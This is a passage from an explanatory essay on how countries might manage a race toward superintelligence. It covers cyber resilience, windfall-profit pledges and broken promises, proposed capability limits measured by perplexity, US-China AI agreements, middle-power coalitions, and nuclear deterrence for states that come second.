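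Resilience has worked against cyberattacks. In February 2022, about an hour before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's army used. Ukraine switched to other links and kept fighting. Estonia keeps copies of its most important state databases in Luxembourg so that it can keep functioning if it loses its own computers. But both countries built these defences against human hackers.

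Both RAND proposals would be weakest in a sudden intelligence explosion. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, which would give countries time to adapt, but he accepts that crossing a single, profound threshold could change this. Resilience also protects a country racing recklessly, since its rivals can no longer threaten to sabotage its programme. Both proposals are written for the United States, which leads in AI and can afford to protect a great deal. Britain or Pakistan would have to choose what to protect, and would probably protect nuclear forces before data centres.

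### A share of the winnings

A windfall clause is a company's promise to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the idea in 2020. If a company pledged half of any annual profit above 1 per cent of world output (roughly $1.2 trillion) and later earned $3 trillion in a year, it would owe $900 billion. The pledge is easy to sign because it costs almost nothing now. A government could make a rival a similar promise, such as guaranteed access to its best models or a share of its tax revenue from AI.

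To remove the rush in David Tan's model, the loser would have to get nearly half of the prize, and it would also have to believe that the winner will share it. If the loser needs 44 per cent and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the winner will keep its promise, the winner has to promise 74 per cent. The winner would be more tempted to break a promise that large. If the loser thinks the chance is below 44 per cent, even a promise of the whole prize isn't enough.

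Such a promise can fail even between close allies, and without anyone having planned to break it, as Britain learned during the first nuclear race. British scientists had helped with the Manhattan Project, and in 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full cooperation would continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries decided to end it. But in 1946 the US Congress ended it with a law against sharing nuclear secrets. By then Roosevelt was dead, Churchill was out of office, and many members of Congress had never heard of the agreement.

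Britain then built its own atomic bomb, and tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957. The United States resumed close cooperation the following year. The Soviet launch of Sputnik had also made Washington keener to share the work, but Britain got better terms once it had something to offer than it had from the promise.

Companies also revise their promises. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to its non-profit parent. In 2025 it removed the cap and instead gave the non-profit a stake of about 26 per cent. That stake could prove worth more than the original promise, but the company changed the terms before any windfall arrived. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that OpenAI also broke a commitment to give a fifth of its computing power to a safety team.

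OpenAI's newer ideas for sharing the gains have met similar doubts. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) describes a 13-page paper in which the company calls for rethinking everything from taxes to the length of the working day, and reports that many readers were asking how far to trust its motives. Even if Americans adopted the whole plan, it would do little to reassure governments such as China's or Brazil's, because taxes and working hours are domestic policy.

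A follower is safer if it receives the benefits before the leader has won. The leader could transfer company shares, place data centres on the follower's territory, or hand over a copy of its model. It could later cancel the shares, but it would have trouble getting the model back, so it would hesitate to hand over a model that could also help design weapons or build a competitor.

The leader could more realistically share some benefits after each advance in AI. If it stops sharing, the follower will notice while it can still restart its own programme or look for allies. This works only if each advance is small. In a rapid intelligence explosion, the leader might already be too strong to resist when it first fails to share.

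### Limits on how far anyone gets ahead

Limiting the winner's lead would reduce how much others need to trust the winner. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI companies would have to show that their safeguards work before crossing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. OpenAI argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

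These limits are based on comparing AI with people rather than with another country's AI. But they would also affect the race, because a leader waiting at a limit lets its rivals catch up.

Companies would need a way to tell when they had reached a limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next pieces of a text the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

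(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

Perplexity is lower for models that predict text better, and a model that gives every correct piece of text a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. Pachocki published OpenAI's own record as a first step. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as admitting that this shows competitors more clearly where the company stands.

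Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls the measure an excellent research tool but warns against relying on it as a limit. The measure describes a model after its first stage of training, when it learns to predict text, and leaves out the reinforcement learning that then teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems. Companies could also game the measure, and capping it would push them to do more reinforcement learning.

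An estimate from open-weight models supports Kaplan's objection. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compared models with the same perplexity and found that newer ones were still better. At fixed perplexity, models improved about 52 per cent as fast as the best open-weight models did overall (uncertainty range 35 to 75 per cent). If the result also holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. The effect might be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve the first stage would put more effort into the second.

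Even a limit that slowed AI progress without stopping it would narrow a lead. Suppose the leader reaches the limit seven months before its rival and then continues at 52 per cent of its old speed. It would make about 3.6 months' worth of progress by the time the rival reached the limit, so the gap in capability would shrink by almost half. This would make second place easier to accept, but a government that wants to stay ahead might object for the same reason.

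Anthropic has also tried slowing down alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

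At that rate, each week of delay gains only 8 to 12 hours, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors haven't agreed to stop. The six weeks may still help Anthropic make its own next model safer. But a rival government that fears an American breakthrough gains almost nothing from a pause at one company.

Agreed limits would also need inspectors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk assessors'. They would track how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee it, and how the company divides its computing power. Chinese officials would want to know whether these evaluators could speak freely, and American officials would want the same access in China, but neither side has what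 it would want.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

So far, the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but not to limit it. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

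Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, as saying that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". That seems to rule out an international body with the power to enforce limits.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how the new understanding will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*,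 2026).

The agreement might prevent an accidental war, but it wouldn't stop a deliberate attack, because a president could order a disarming strike planned by AI without violating it. On AI more broadly, Trump told the meeting that he opposed global regulation, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

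Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies can rent in foreign data centres. AsiaOne reports that Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The United States is trying to extend its lead while discussing how to manage the dangers. This may make sense for Washington, but it gives China no reason to expect coming second to be any better.

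Cold War agreements also began with communication. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first treaties limiting strategic weapons in 1972. One of these restricted missile defences, and a 1974 amendment limited each side to 100 interceptors at a single site. The treaty thus limited the defences that British and French missiles would face around Moscow, although neither country was a party to it.

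An AI agreement similar to the missile defence treaty could restrict the uses that most threaten a country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, such as tampering with launch systems. Either side could then keep a lead in medicine or business software without leaving the other defenceless. But compliance would be harder to verify, because satellites could count interceptors and radars but can't detect software that tracks submarines. The missile defence treaty also lasted only as long as both superpowers wanted it. The United States gave six months' notice in December 2001 and then withdrew.

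### Countries that cannot lead

Most countries will have no say in how the leading powers limit themselves. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that middle powers should work together, on AI as well as on trade and defence, so that they don't have to choose between the great powers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if advanced AI doesn't bring a decisive advantage, the winner can't dominate the other countries when they act together, and those countries may eventually catch up.

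A coalition would have more computing power than its members' low profile in the AI race suggests. Epoch AI's figures for the United States and China leave about 18 per cent of the computing capacity added since 2022 for everyone else. That is a quarter of the American share but nearly twice the Chinese share, and China has stayed within months of the frontier. But this capacity is spread over dozens of countries, much of it belongs to American companies, and a coalition would have to agree on whose model to train and who could use it.

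Some governments are paying for domestic computing capacity. In February 2025 the European Commission announced plans for AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Five of them would hold about half a million chips. Epoch AI compares China's smuggled chips to 660,000 H100s, although chips newer than the H100 are more powerful. A domestic data centre protects a country if a foreign cloud company cuts off its service, but not if the American government blocks sales of replacement chips or makes them conditional on who may use the chips. The November restrictions on renting computing power abroad show that Washington is willing to set such conditions.

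Open-weight models need less money, and they need less trust because nobody can recall a copy that a country has already downloaded. But the copy goes out of date. If a country relies on a model six months behind the frontier and its suppliers stop releasing new ones, a year later it will be 18 months behind. The leader's AI will then be 2.8 times as capable if capability doubles every year, or 64 times as capable if it doubles every three months. A foreign model could also contain flaws that its new owner can't find.

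Middle powers control supplies the leader needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korea makes much of their memory. Together they could threaten to stop supplying a country that abused its lead. But the leader's existing chips would keep running for years, so a cutoff would take effect slowly. The dependence is also mutual. ASML makes the light sources for its best machines in California, and the Netherlands has blocked sales of those machines to China since 2019 under American pressure.

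### Something like a submarine

Britain's missile submarines protect it because they would keep working even if every other country turned hostile, and because they could destroy an attacker's cities. An open-weight model running on a country's own chips would also keep working, so it could keep hospitals, factories and air defences running without anyone's permission, but it couldn't punish an attacker. Control over part of the chip supply could hurt the country leading in AI, but only slowly and only if several governments kept up the restrictions.

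Cyber weapons would be a weaker deterrent than nuclear warheads for the country in second place, even though open-weight models can now write working exploits. A country can reveal that it has a warhead without making it less effective, but it can't prove that it has found a serious flaw in another country's power grid without giving that country a chance to fix it. The country with the best AI would also be the best at finding and fixing its own flaws.

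Britain and France would therefore still rely on their nuclear-armed submarines for deterrence if they came second in AI. They would need AI good enough to test whether the submarines can still hide and whether a launch order would still reach them, but they wouldn't need to match the leader's models in general. That is a much smaller task than winning the race, and the two countries could share it, though it would become harder every time the leader's AI improved.

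A country without nuclear weapons has no equivalent deterrent. Its own AI might discourage an attacker that cares only modestly about winning, but against a determined rival with much better AI, the country would need an ally that could retaliate.
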